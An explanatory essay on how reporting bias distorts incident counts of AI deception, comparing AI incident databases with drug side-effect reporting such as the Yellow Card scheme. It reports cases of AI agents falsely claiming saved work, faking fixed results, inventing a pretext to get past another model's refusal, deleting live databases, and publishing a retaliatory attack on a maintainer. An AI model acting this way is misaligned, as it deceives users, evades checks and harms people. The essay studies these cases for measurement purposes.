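# How reporting bias distorts what we know about deceptive behavior in deployed AI

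## Where do reports of AI deception come from, and what do they share with drug side-effect reports?

An AI system behaves deceptively when it causes, or tries to cause, a false belief in a way that serves a goal, for instance by claiming to have done work it did not do. Researchers can provoke this behavior in a laboratory, but outsiders find it much harder to learn what systems do after release. Most of the public evidence about released systems comes from incident collections, which gather reports of AI events from news stories, social media or direct submissions. Most of this material comes from people who chose to speak up. Reporting bias is the distortion that arises when the events people report differ from the events that occur. Medicines regulators have dealt with it for decades, because much of what they learn about side effects also comes from voluntary reports.

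One event in such a collection involves Claude Opus 4.6, a language model from Anthropic, working as a coding agent (a program that uses a model to carry out tasks on a computer). The agent told its user that it had saved some files to disk, but it had only kept them in its context window, the stretch of text a model can work with at one time. The user asked it twice to check, and it confirmed that the job was done. The software then compacted the context, condensing older text to make room, and the data was lost. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) lists the case as an example of strategic deception.

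Several things had to happen before that event was recorded in a table. Someone had to find out that the claim was false. The loss of the data revealed this, and if the work had ended before the compaction, the claim might have passed for true. Someone then had to decide to post about it on X (formerly Twitter) and include a screenshot or a link to the conversation, because the researchers collected only posts that had one. The post also had to match their search terms. One language model had to classify it as possibly relevant, and a second had to rate the evidence as good enough. If a user redid the work and told nobody, the incident was not recorded.

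### Drug side effects and the Yellow Card

An account like that post is a spontaneous report, meaning that someone chose to make it rather than giving it as part of a study. Pharmacovigilance, the monitoring of medicines for harmful effects after they go on sale, relies heavily on such reports. In the UK, health professionals, members of the public and drug companies send them to the Yellow Card scheme, run by the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA). The *Report of an Independent Review of Access to the Yellow Card Scheme* traces the scheme to the thalidomide disaster, in which a sedative caused severe birth defects when pregnant women took it. Health professionals can file reports from within several existing clinical software systems, according to the MHRA's guidance for reporters, *The Yellow Card scheme*.

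A Yellow Card records someone's suspicion that a drug caused a problem the patient had after taking it. MHRA's *Interactive Drug Analysis Profile*, the public listing of these reports, carries a warning that the connection is unproven.

Regulators accept such weak evidence because it can be used to detect reactions that trials miss. MHRA's *Yellow Card* appeal to reporters points out that some reactions appear only when many different people take a medicine for a long time. No trial before licensing can reproduce those conditions. MHRA's *Contribution of Yellow Cards to identifying safety issues* credits the scheme with numerous discoveries, many of them effects that nobody had previously connected with the medicine. Bias does fairly little damage here, because a handful of well-described cases can justify a closer look at a drug even if the people who reported them are very unrepresentative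 of the people who take it.

The MHRA tells people who request its figures that they cannot use them to estimate how often side effects occur, since it knows little about how many people took a medicine and had no reaction. The Committee on Safety of Medicines, a UK advisory body, explained more fully that nobody knows the total number of reactions or the number of patients using the drug. A rate is the first number divided by the second. The first is unknown because of underreporting, the share of real events that are never reported. The second is the exposure, or denominator, which is the number of opportunities for the event to occur.

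The numerator, the number of reports, is also unstable. According to the MHRA, reporting depends on how serious a reaction is, how easily people recognize it, how widely the medicine is used, and how much publicity it has had. When publicity links an event to a particular product and extra reports of that event follow, specialists call the effect notoriety bias. Reporters' habits matter too. In 2018 hospital pharmacists sent in 380 fewer Yellow Cards than the year before, a fall of 11%, and general practitioners sent 280 fewer. The MHRA treated the drop as a decline in reporting, not as evidence of safer medicines, and asked people to report more.

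The agency uses sources other than Yellow Card reports to find out how common a reaction is. MHRA's *Pharmacovigilance* lists clinical and epidemiological studies, and databases of illness and death, among the sources that can confirm a suspected reaction and help assess its frequency. The Yellow Card scheme is passive surveillance, in which the people in charge wait for reports to arrive. In active surveillance, they look for events in a defined population whether or not anyone reports them.

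### What the AI collections admit

Four public collections of reports matter most for AI deception, and each has its own case definition, the written criteria for whether a report counts.

The oldest collection of these reports is the AI Incident Database. Its founder, McGregor (2026), writes in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* that the work began in late 2018 and was inspired by aviation's systematic study of its accidents. Human editors build each entry from already published accounts, mostly in the news. In *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024) explain that the editors define an incident as alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment that implicates an AI system. This definition excludes lies that caused no harm or near harm.

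The AI Incident Database had more than 750 incidents in 2024, and its home page, *Welcome to the Artificial Intelligence Incident Database*, showed an incident numbered 1697 in September 2026. Very few of these incidents concern deception by an AI system. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026), an editor's survey of the 109 entries added from February to April, put seven in the group for agents and workflow software. Five of those concern agents that reportedly deleted files or databases or contributed to an outage. The next roundup (Atherton, 2026) covered 148 entries added from May to July and put 11 in a broader group that also included cybersecurity. Much of the rest involved people using AI to deceive or abuse other people through scams, political fakes and sexual imagery.

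Atherton describes how reports of manipulated media around an election in Kosovo led to a search back through local coverage, which added a cluster of Kosovo incidents to the database. That cluster is not evidence that Kosovo has an unusual number of AI incidents. Paeth and colleagues raise another difficulty, which they call multiplicity. A popular language model can fail thousands of people in nearly the same way, and editors have to decide whether to count that as one incident or thousands. The same problem arises with an agent that habitually reports unfinished work as finished.

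The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, has a larger and far more automated collection, the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, which draws every item from the news. According to OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news aggregator processes over 150,000 articles a day and groups them into events. Language models then sort roughly 1,000 AI-related events a day into incidents, hazards and everything else. An incident must involve actual harm, while a hazard is any event that could plausibly lead to harm, which is a broad category. The front page of OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* listed about 18,712 incidents and hazards in November 2026, including Poland's acquisition of military drones.

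The OECD accepts that the incidents in its monitor are probably only a subset of what happens. How the monitor counts them is just as important. In August 2026 newspapers reported that a British project had logged more than 300 cases in July of AI systems lying, ignoring instructions or otherwise escaping their users' control. The monitor counts all of those cases as one incident, OECD's *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026). An entry from March, OECD's *AI Chatbots Increasingly Disobey Instructions and Cause Real-World Harm* (2026), similarly gathers press coverage of chatbots that deleted emails without permission and deceived users. If a chatbot deletes a user's files and the press doesn't report it, the monitor records no incident.

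METR, an organization that tests the capabilities of AI agents, keeps a small catalogue, *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, that deals more directly with deception. It includes cases in which an agent clearly acted against its user's intention, and METR grades each for overreach (how far the agent knowingly exceeded its task) and for deception. In June 2026 it held 44 incidents, 25 of them with elements of both. Eighteen incidents came from METR's own capability tests, where staff found more than 100 solutions they judged to be cheating and picked out the most interesting after a quick review. Two came from companies that shared them anonymously.

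The remaining 24 came from public documents, 21 of them from Anthropic's system cards, the reports that the company publishes about its models, and three from an OpenAI blog post. METR believes that most of the 24 happened during real use. The imbalance reflects how much each company publishes. A developer that never looked for deception, or didn't publish what it found, would not appear in the catalogue, and METR says that it cannot rule out much more severe incidents that companies missed or withheld. Drug companies' reports appear in the same listings as everyone else's. McGregor had hoped that AI companies would likewise contribute to a shared record, and argues that they hold back because a written account of harm could be used against them in court.

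The last of the four is the Loss of Control Observatory, the British project behind those July headlines. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London research organization, runs it with money from the UK government's AI Security Institute, and it relies on what users post on X, as The News International's *AI 'loss of control' cases nearly double in a month* (2026) reported. By late August it had counted 1,664 incidents for 2026, according to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *报告称2026年已记录1664起AI失控事件，7月环比增93.76%* (2026). Of the four, it most resembles a Yellow Card scheme for AI, because it starts from what ordinary users report and doesn't depend on a journalist or developer taking an interest.

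### From 3.4 million posts to 698 incidents

Shaffer Shane and colleagues published the Observatory's method in detail for the period from 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026. They began with a keyword search for posts that mentioned AI, contained either a term associated with scheming or an expression of something like shock or fear, and included an image or a link to a shared chat. The search returned 3,391,950 posts.

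A cheap, fast language model then screened all the posts, with instructions to keep anything doubtful. It removed 94.6% and left 183,420. At this stage the researchers wanted high sensitivity (the share of true cases that a detector flags) and accepted poor specificity (the share of non-cases that it correctly leaves unflagged). At the next stage they put specificity first. After testing nine models, they chose Claude Opus 4.6, a stronger model and the same one that lost the user's files. It read each remaining post along with its images and scored the evidence from 0 to 9, with instructions to be conservative. Only 895 posts scored 5 or higher, about one in 205 of those it read.

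Several of the 895 posts described the same events. Software grouped posts with similar summaries, then merged groups that had similar enough wording and involved the same product and the same kind of action within 60 days. The researchers checked 14 viral incidents by hand. They ended up with 698 unique incidents, though they note that the merging may have missed some duplicates and combined some distinct events.

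The Observatory's figures cannot show how often AI systems deceive people. Prevalence is the share of some stated unit, such as conversations or agent tasks, in which deceptive behavior occurs, and the Observatory has no count of conversations or tasks. The 3,391,950 are posts that contained certain words and an attachment, so dividing the last number above by the first, which gives about one in 4,860, does not measure prevalence.

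Some of the Observatory's 698 incidents involved no deception. Scheming means covertly pursuing goals that a system's developer or user did not intend, but the Observatory counts "scheming-related" incidents, a wider class that includes disobedience without concealment. In one of its examples, an agent openly bulk-deleted or archived hundreds of emails while its owner repeatedly told it to stop.

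Shaffer Shane and colleagues report that the AI Incident Database had captured only a small fraction of the incidents they collected. Some spectacular ones appeared in both collections, including an agent that wiped a user's entire D: drive and another that published a blog post attacking a volunteer software maintainer who had rejected its code. Newspapers are unlikely to cover an AI's false assurance about some saved files, so a collection built on news will tend to miss the kind of event that matters most here.

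The researchers concede that some posts may be fabricated or exaggerated despite their filters, but point out that the Yellow Card scheme for drug side effects also works with reports that nobody can guarantee are reliable. Both schemes record suspicions, and both depend on somebody noticing a problem. The researchers also acknowledge that neither scheme has a count of total use to compare the number of reports against.

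Reports of AI deception differ from drug side-effect reports in two ways. A person who fills in a Yellow Card is writing to a regulator, while a person who posts on X is writing for an audience and may never learn that the Observatory exists. The larger difference is that a rash is visible whatever the patient believes about it, whereas people who have been successfully deceived are satisfied and do not file complaints. User reports therefore describe deceptions that users noticed, either at the time or later.

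### What a count is made of

The route from the user's screen to the database can be written as a single line of arithmetic:

**Expected reports = N × p × r × s × c + F**

N is the exposure, such as the number of tasks that people gave to AI agents in a month. The true rate, p, is the share of those tasks in which deceptive behavior occurred. The chance that someone recognizes the deception is r, the chance that a person who recognizes it reports it is s, and the chance that the collection captures the report is c. F is the number of false reports, which describe no real deception. The expected count is the average number of distinct events that chance would produce, after merging duplicates. Each of the three chances applies only to cases that passed the previous step, so they can be multiplied even when the steps influence one another.

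Suppose people give agents 1,000,000 tasks in a month and 1% involve deception, which makes 10,000 deceptive events. Users recognize a quarter of these, or 2,500, and one in ten of those leads to a post, for a total of 250 posts. The collectors' search and filters catch 40% of the posts, so the collection gains 100 entries. For simplicity, assume at first that there are no false reports. All of these numbers are invented, as are the changes in the table, each of which raises the next month's count to 200.

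| What changed | From | To | An imaginable cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure (N) | 1,000,000 tasks | 2,000,000 tasks | A popular new agent comes out |
| True rate (p) | 1% | 2% | A new model deceives more often |
| Recognition (r) | 25% | 50% | Software starts showing users which files exist |
| Reporting (s) | 10% | 20% | A viral post makes such stories fashionable |
| Capture (c) | 40% | 80% | The collectors improve their search terms |
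| False reports (F) | 0 | 100 | People post ordinary bugs as lies |
| Exposure and true rate together | 1,000,000 tasks at 1% | 4,000,000 tasks at 0.5% | Use spreads while agents become more honest |

In the last row, agents deceive half as often per task, but the count still doubles. Small changes can have the same effect. If all five multiplied factors rise by just 15%, the count slightly more than doubles, because 1.15 to the fifth power is 2.01. The count can also hide a real increase in deception. If a new model deceives twice as often but users catch it half as often, the count stays the same.

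The Observatory's published funnel, which narrows 3,391,950 posts to 698 incidents, covers only the final steps, c and F. The losses at r and s happen earlier, among people who noticed nothing or said nothing, so better filters cannot recover them. Better filters can still make the collection more trustworthy as a list of things that have happened, which is what Shaffer Shane and colleagues mean when they call their examples proofs of existence. A single authentic transcript is enough to show that a behavior has occurred, much as a few good Yellow Cards can be enough to open an inquiry into a drug.

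The researchers also suggest that their data, though unreliable for absolute numbers, can indicate whether prevalence is rising or falling. That requires N, r, s, c and F all to stay constant or change by measured amounts. The researchers do not claim that this was the case. When their monthly count rose almost fivefold, they listed wider use of agents and changes in reporting among the possible explanations.

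Shaffer Shane and colleagues also write that the true rate is almost certainly higher than their data suggests. Their data can't be used to calculate a rate, because it is a count without a denominator. But the true number of deceptions is higher than their count if the deceptions the Observatory missed outnumber the false reports it included, which seems very likely. They say nobody can determine the size of the gap without AI developers' internal monitoring data.

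## How can one tell a deceptive act from an ordinary error in a report?

Some of the false reports in a collection (F in the formula above) are made up. In others, the user honestly reports a false statement the model made but mistakes it for a lie. Language models make false statements for many reasons unrelated to deception, and a post on X usually shows the statement with little evidence of the reason.

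### Rival explanations for a false claim

The coding agent described earlier told its user it had saved some files when it had only kept them in its context window. A report like that has at least six possible explanations.

| Explanation | How it would produce the claim | What would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Fabrication without a goal | The model writes what usually follows a request to save files | Similar false claims turn up where nothing depends on them |
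| Misread instructions | The model takes "save" to mean "keep in memory" | The files appear once the user names a folder |
| Lost context | The record of what the agent did has dropped out of its context | The false claim comes after a compaction |
| User prompting | The user asked for a mock session or a lying character | The full conversation contains the request |
| Doctored screenshot | The model never wrote the words | No log or shared chat matches the picture |
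| Deception | The claim serves a goal, such as ending the user's checks | The claim disappears when the user can easily check it |

In this case the agent had already given its assurances that the data was saved when compaction destroyed it, so lost context can't explain why it gave them. The user explicitly asked it twice to verify, which makes a misunderstanding less likely. It is much harder to tell deception from fabrication without a goal, because in both cases the log shows a confident assurance with no save before it.

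An innocent explanation is easy to miss. In another incident that Shaffer Shane and colleagues list, Claude wrote a message approving a deployment as though the user had sent it, deployed the site, and then insisted that the user had given the approval. The researchers call the message fake, but a model that had mistaken its own words for the user's would have done and said the same things.

Faked evidence is a separate problem. Shaffer Shane and colleagues regard links to shared chats as impossible to doctor, but those links come from chatbot interfaces. The systems that delete databases are agents working on a user's computer, and they mostly leave screenshots, which anyone can edit. Even a real transcript can mislead if the user set up the behavior in earlier instructions that the reader can't see. People do stage AI behavior. According to 404 Media's *Ars Technica pulls article with AI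 fabricated quotes about AI generated article*, Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, contained a huge amount of human activity posing as impressive AI behavior. To guard against fakes, the Observatory's classifier gives lower scores to jokes, promotions, scams and implausible evidence. Its researchers suggest contacting the original poster if a use of the data calls for more certainty.

### Does deception require intent?

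Even a complete log would not settle whether an act was deceptive, because people define deception differently. The survey *AI Deception* (2025) uses a behavioral definition, which counts signals as deceptive if they lead someone to a false belief and to actions that benefit the system, regardless of what happened inside it. An earlier survey with the same main title, *AI Deception* (2023), likewise doesn't strictly require a goal of producing false beliefs, and notes that it is controversial whether today's systems have goals or beliefs.

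Other definitions require intent. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) uses Ward and colleagues' test of whether the system would have acted differently if the outcome had been guaranteed anyway. Suppose the user was certain to be satisfied whatever the agent wrote. If the agent would still have claimed to have saved the files, it did not make the claim in order to satisfy the user, and on this definition it did not deceive for that purpose. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023), a proposal for European law, also requires intent and adds that the act must be likely to cause significant harm.

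Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, use levels of deception drawn from the study of animals. A stick insect involuntarily deceives predators with its body. A dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play may have learned that whining gets the door opened. A poker player bluffs because of a belief about what the opponent will think. An agent that reports unfinished work as finished could easily be like the dog, if training rewarded it whenever a reviewer believed the work was done. In late 2025, Smith and colleagues thought that much apparent deception outside the laboratory was learned in this way, and that models of the time might not deceive strategically in natural settings at all.

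The count depends heavily on the definition. Shaffer Shane and colleagues give eight examples under the heading of strategic deception. Judging by their short summaries, seven fit the behavioral definition. The exception is a model that left 567 test questions blank and then began considering ways to fake completion, but apparently didn't fool anyone.

Only two of the eight incidents have good evidence of intent apart from a confession. In one, Claude Code asked Gemini to transcribe a video. It made up a reason only after Gemini refused, saying the request was to help people with hearing impairments. In the other, Gemini's written reasoning contained a plan to hide how it knew something about the user. A third is arguable, since the agent produced fake results that made a broken dashboard look fixed. The number of deceptions among the eight is therefore either seven or about two, depending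 on what counts as evidence of intent.

Both counts are valid, but an outsider with a screenshot can consistently apply only the behavioral definition. Its phrase "benefit to the system" is loose, though. It might cover an invented citation that pleases the user, and then it would cover almost any hallucination.

### Confessions and written reasoning

At least seven of the incidents that Shaffer Shane and colleagues describe include some kind of admission by the AI. One system admitted to inventing the results of trading tests "to sound authoritative". Another said it had faked a repair "so you'd stop being angry".

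A model's admission can cover both what it did and why. The user can check what it did, for example by looking in a log to see whether the tests ran. The motive it gives is much weaker evidence, because a model answering an accusation works largely from the text of the conversation, which now includes the user's suggestion that it lied. In the weakest example, an agent recommended a design that kept it at the center of a system, then agreed under questioning that this reflected a "control bias". Apart from that admission, there was only technical advice to report.

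Models tend to agree with the person they are talking to. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) reports that models trained for warmth made 6.8 percentage points more errors than the original models on plain questions, and 12.1 points more when the user expressed both a false belief and an emotion. An angry user who is convinced that the AI lied also expresses an emotion and a belief that may be false. The experiment used factual questions, not accusations, so its results only suggest how a model might respond to such a user.

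A model's account of its own behavior can also be wrong or misleading. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) found introspection unreliable in Llama 3.3 70B, an older open model often used in lie-detection experiments. They also trained Qwen models to deny a hidden behavior when asked about it, even while the models' written reasoning acknowledged it.

For claims about the world, one can instead ask the model again without the pressure. *Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues* (2025) did this for cases where models had gone along with a false assumption in a user's question. When asked directly, the models correctly called the assumption false 51% to 75% of the time, so ignorance was usually not why they had gone along with it. Other kinds of error are still possible, so this doesn't establish that the models intended to mislead.

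The reasoning that some models write before answering is better evidence than a confession, because it comes before anyone has accused them. Smith and colleagues consider a stated plan to deceive generally unambiguous, at least for the models of 2025. Shaffer Shane and colleagues are more cautious, citing research showing that written reasoning doesn't always reflect what produced the answer. Both groups agree that reasoning that mentions no such plan proves little, since a model might deceive without writing the plan down.

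Users may also see only a second model's summary of the reasoning. Shaffer Shane and colleagues reproduce a screenshot in which Claude's summarizer refuses to continue because the reasoning it received contains hidden, encoded text. They present this as a possible case of one model deceiving another, but acknowledge that they couldn't verify the transcript. A technical fault or a prank by the user would look much the same.

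### How drug safety grades a suspicion

A doctor who sees a rash after a course of antibiotics has a similar problem, since the infection or another medicine might have caused it. Drug safety reviewers handle this in two steps. They first check the event against a written case definition, which lists the signs that must appear together for it to count as anaphylaxis, for example. They then do a causality assessment, grading how likely it is that the drug was responsible.

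The Uppsala Monitoring Centre's *Clinical assessment* describes the WHO-UMC system, which the centre developed with the World Health Organization's monitoring program. The system sorts individual reports of suspected drug reactions into six categories. A report is "certain" if the timing is plausible, no disease or other drug can explain the event, and the patient's response to stopping the drug fits. If necessary, the reaction must also return when the patient takes the drug again, which doctors call rechallenge. A "probable" report does not need rechallenge. In a "possible" case the timing is reasonable but something else could also explain the event, and in an "unlikely" one the timing is poor and other explanations are plausible. The last two categories are for reports that await more data and reports that nobody can assess.

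The Naranjo score, published in 1981, adds up points for the answers to ten similar questions, giving a total between −4 and 13. An event gets two points if it follows the drug, two if it recurs when the drug is given again, and two if it has no other likely cause. A total of 9 or more means "definite", 5 to 8 "probable", 1 to 4 "possible", and anything lower "doubtful".

Some of this carries over well to AI. An agent's log records its actions and claims in order, often to the second, so timing is easier to judge than in medicine. Investigators can also look for alternative causes, though the list of alternatives is new. Paeth and colleagues describe an AI incident classification that already marks technical causes as known, likely or potential.

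Rechallenge, which means repeating the conditions to see whether the event recurs, should work even better for software than for drugs, because a researcher can run the same task a hundred times without harming anyone. But recurrence alone doesn't reveal deception, because a hallucination can also recur. A researcher can test for deception by changing something that would matter to a deceiver, for instance by telling the agent that a program will list the saved files afterwards. Smith and colleagues recommend experiments of this type. These experiments require the original model, the full context and the same tools, none of which a screenshot provides.

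A drug level measured in the blood can also add a point to the Naranjo score. The nearest equivalent for AI would be a reading of the model's internal state. Cooney and colleagues trained models to lie, then tested three detectors that use the models' internal activity or output probabilities. The detectors' typical accuracy was between 0.50 and 0.65, where 0.50 is no better than guessing.

More fundamentally, causality assessment is designed to establish whether a drug caused a reaction such as a rash. When a transcript is authentic, there is no doubt that the model produced the sentence, but a reviewer still has to determine what the sentence was for. Because drugs have no aims, pharmacology has no scale for judging this.

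The medical scales don't produce much agreement either. In *Development and Inter-Rater Reliability of the Liverpool Adverse Drug Reaction Causality Assessment*, seven assessors graded 37 published cases with a newer tool and called 21% of their combined assessments definite. The doctors who had published the cases had used the Naranjo score and called 8% definite. Verdicts were already known to vary with the method when Varallo, Planeta and colleagues (2017), in *Imputation of adverse drug reactions*, had four judges apply ten methods to 44 hospital cases. The Uppsala Monitoring Centre usually wants more than one report before it treats a suspicion as a safety signal.

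### The Observatory's scale from 0 to 9

The Observatory's rubric serves much the same purpose as these medical scales. A score of 0 means the post is irrelevant, 1 means it shows a plain error or a user's own misuse, and 2 means it makes a claim with no evidence. At 3 there is some evidence, but an innocent explanation is at least as plausible. At 4 the behavior is unusual and documented, but innocent explanations remain plausible. Only posts that score 5 or higher are counted. At 5 the evidence is clear and innocent explanations are less plausible, though the evidence may be partial or the behavior may be minor. A 6 means there is strong evidence of something limited, a 7 means the behavior would concern a skeptical expert, and 8 and 9 are for severe or clearly strategic behavior.

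This scale mixes the strength of the evidence with the seriousness of the act, so a flawless transcript of a small lie will usually score no higher than 6. The instructions also conflict, because the rubric gives a bare claim a 2 while a separate rule gives any post without a transcript a 0. One of the published examples has no transcript, which the researchers acknowledge is a rare exception.

To check the scoring, two expert reviewers graded 52 posts, and the researchers measured agreement with quadratic weighted kappa:

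**κ = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)**

The measure squares the gap between two scores, so a three-point gap counts nine times as much as a one-point gap. The chance level is the disagreement that would result from pairing the two sets of scores at random. Perfect agreement gives 1 and random pairing gives 0. The reviewers reached 0.70, meaning their disagreement was 30% of the chance level. Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.77 against the reviewers' consensus, the best result of the nine models tested.

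That is respectable, but the model did not necessarily outperform the humans. The researchers compared it with the average of two people who had already talked through their larger differences, which is steadier than one person's judgment. They also used the same 52 posts to select the model and to score it. They had picked those posts to include examples of every behavior as well as posts with none, and kappa tends to be high when cases differ so widely. The test shows that the model's judgments roughly match those of two experts, but all three can agree and be wrong if a post leaves out the innocent explanation.

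Fifty-two posts are also too few to detect a false alarm rate of one in 500. If that share of the 183,420 screened posts wrongly scored 5 or more, there would be about 367 false entries.

The cutoff matters even more, as the published scores show.

| Lowest score counted | Incidents | Share of the 698 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 698 | 100% |
| 6 | 182 | 26% |
| 7 | 30 | 4% |
| 8 | 1 | 0.1% |
| 9 | 0 | 0% |

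There were 516 incidents with a score of 5, 152 with a 6, 29 with a 7 and one with an 8. Raising the cutoff from 5 to 6 removes almost three-quarters of them. When the human reviewers' scores for a post differed by one or two points, the procedure averaged them.

### The attack on a matplotlib maintainer

The only incident with an 8 took place in February 2026. An agent calling itself MJ Rathbun submitted a change to matplotlib, a widely used Python charting library. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, closed the request. The agent then published a blog post accusing him of prejudice and gatekeeping.

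In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh considered whether a person had told the agent to retaliate or the behavior had emerged from its "soul" file, an editable description of its personality. The agent's activity records showed it working at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours, and it published the attack eight hours in. Shambaugh took this as good evidence that the agent was acting autonomously at the time, but still couldn't tell whether its operator had directed the attack. The agent's own account didn't settle the question, because it wrote both that its operator had given it guidance and that it had deployed itself.

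The operator later came forward anonymously and called the project a "social experiment", according to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*. The soul file described the agent as a "scientific programming God" with strong opinions and told it not to let humans or AI "bully or intimidate" it, according to Cyber Magazine (2026). Shaffer Shane and colleagues rightly stress that these instructions were not explicitly designed to trigger an attack. But telling an agent not to let anyone bully it gives it some encouragement to retaliate, so user prompting looks like at least part of the cause. Nobody can easily rerun the episode, because the operator had switched between models from several companies, according to a later post by Shambaugh that Longterm Wiki reproduces.

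It is also doubtful that this was deception. The agent acted openly, and its central complaint, that Shambaugh had turned it away for being an AI, was largely correct, since matplotlib requires a human to be involved in new contributions. Its claim that he had acted out of insecurity was doubtful, and the agent had no way of knowing whether it was true. This might count as deception under the behavioral definition, because the agent used the post to promote a probably false belief in order to get code accepted, and about a quarter of the comments Shambaugh saw took its side. But there is no evidence that the agent knew the claim was false. The Observatory's highest-scoring incident is therefore a weak example of deception, although the agent clearly behaved badly.

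The news site Ars Technica covered the same affair using quotations that Shambaugh had never said or written, and later admitted that AI had generated them. Shambaugh's blog blocks AI tools, and he guesses that a chatbot couldn't open it and made up plausible sentences instead, which would be fabrication without any goal.

### A deleted database

In another of the Observatory's incidents, Claude Code ran "terraform destroy" and deleted a live system, including a database of two and a half years of students' submissions. An agent covertly pursuing its own ends could do this, but so could one that had mistaken the live system for a disposable copy. Shaffer Shane and colleagues' description contains no false statement by the agent that would favor the first explanation. They mention a similar case in which Google's Antigravity, asked to clear a cache, directed a delete command at a whole drive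 instead of one project folder.

The researchers concede that it is difficult to verify that strategic scheming caused the more severe harms in their collection, and that poor understanding of instructions or consequences may explain them better. This seems hard to reconcile with their rubric, which is supposed to keep an incident's score below 5 when an innocent explanation is at least as plausible. Their collection of 698 incidents includes both deletions.

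One post in the collection described a Replit agent that wiped a codebase during a test run and then, according to the user, lied about it. The wipe may have been a mistake even if the later statement was deceptive, so the two need separate judgments. METR allows for this by grading overreach and deception separately. In five of the incidents in its catalogue, the agent took active steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review.

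## How much deception goes unreported, and would a legal duty to report fix that?

An incident collection can be too large because of false reports or too small because some events go unreported. Drug researchers have measured underreporting many times. They search intensively for adverse reactions among a group of patients, usually in hospitals or general practices, and then check how many of those reactions were reported to the authorities.

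*Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviews 37 studies of this kind from 12 countries. In the median study, 94% of the reactions went unreported. The middle half of the studies ranged from 82% to 98%.

Some later papers misquote this median. About half of the studies found more than 94% underreporting and about half found less, but *Factors associated with underreporting of adverse drug reactions by patients* (Costa, Abeijon and colleagues, 2023) gives the figure as "more than 94%", and *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* presents it as a maximum, "as high as 94%".

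For correcting a count, the spread of the estimates matters more than the midpoint. If 82% of reactions go unreported, each report represents between five and six reactions. At 94% it represents about 17, and at 98% it represents 50. The highest figure is nine times the lowest, and half of the studies fell outside this range.

Serious reactions were reported at somewhat higher rates, though not in every setting. Across nineteen studies of specific serious reactions to particular drugs, a median of 85% went unreported. In general practice, Hazell and Shakir found that a median of 95% of all reactions went unreported, compared with 80% of the more serious ones. In hospitals, the median for the more serious reactions was still 95%.

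All of these percentages are shares of the reactions that the intensive search found. A reaction that the search also missed doesn't appear in either count.

### How the gap varies from one event to another

Barrow, Waller and Wise (2006), in *Comparison of hospital episodes with ‘drug‐induced’ disorders*, compared Yellow Cards with hospital records of drug-related admissions in the UK from 1996 to 2000. Across 20 types of reaction, the number of Yellow Cards ranged from 0 to 130% of the number of admissions. For fatal reactions, the range was 7% to 168%.

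A true reporting rate can't exceed 100%, so a figure above that suggests the hospital records missed some cases or classified them differently. Even so, there were generally too few Yellow Cards, although a doctor had already diagnosed and recorded each hospital case. In the earlier formula, recognition (r) was complete for these cases, but many were still lost at the reporting step (s).

The US has a similar scheme for vaccines, the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS). Miller, McNeil and colleagues (2020), in *The reporting sensitivity of the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS)*, estimated what share of real cases VAERS captures. They divided the number of reports per million doses by the rate other researchers had found in the health records of about nine million people. The table gives some of their results and three older estimates they cite.

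| Event | Share of cases that VAERS captured |
|---|---|
| Rash after the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine | Under 1% |
| Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder, after a seasonal flu vaccine | 12% |
| Anaphylaxis, a severe allergic reaction, after flu vaccines | 13% |
| Anaphylaxis after the MMR vaccine | 25% |
| Intussusception, a bowel blockage, after the rotavirus vaccine | 47% |
| Polio caused by the oral polio vaccine | 68% |
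| Anaphylaxis after the 2009 swine flu vaccine | 76% |

The same reporting scheme, using the same forms, captured 68% of polio cases but under 1% of rashes. Even for a single reaction, anaphylaxis, the capture rate varied almost sixfold depending on the vaccine. Some of the estimates are shaky. The 64% figure for Guillain-Barré syndrome after a human papillomavirus vaccine, for example, depends on a single case in the health records. But noise can't plausibly explain the gap between polio and rashes.

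Severe reactions don't always get reported either. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* cites a Canadian study of 674 episodes of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening skin reaction. Canada's national program had received reports of only 4% of them. By contrast, staff at one Australian center had reported 71.6% of 81 patients with severe skin reactions.

### Why people don't report

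*Factors Associated with Underreporting of Adverse Drug Reactions by Health Care Professionals* (García-Abeijon, Costa and colleagues, 2023) reviews 65 studies that asked professionals why they underreport adverse drug reactions. It sorts their answers using a 1976 list known as the "seven deadly sins" of underreporting.

The most common reason was ignorance, which appeared in 86.2% of the studies. It covers failing to recognize a reaction, not knowing how to report one, and believing that only serious reactions need to be reported. Lethargy, which includes having no time, appeared in 84.6%. Complacency, the belief that dangerous drugs never reach the market, appeared in 46.2%. These are percentages of studies, not doctors. In the studies that mentioned each reason, the average share of respondents who gave it was 37.8% for ignorance, 33.3% for lethargy and 28.6% for complacency.

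In 12 of the studies, professionals said that reporting was not their responsibility, and in six they worried about confidentiality. Neither reason for not reporting had appeared in the team's previous review, in 2009.

Patients gave similar reasons for not reporting in the 13 studies that Costa and colleagues reviewed. Ignorance came up in ten studies, and complacency and lethargy in six each. Some patients said they hadn't reported because the reaction had cleared up or because reporting was their doctor's job. In the three studies that found a link with education, better-educated patients were more likely to report.

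Both reviews probably understate how much goes unreported. People who don't fill in reporting forms may well also skip questionnaires about them, and none of the studies in either review described the people who didn't respond.

Most of these reasons would apply to someone who catches an AI agent in a lie. If the user redoes the work, the problem is already fixed. A user who thinks everyone knows that chatbots make things up sees no reason to tell anyone. Writing a post also takes time, and the user has already lost some because of the agent.

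### Four filters

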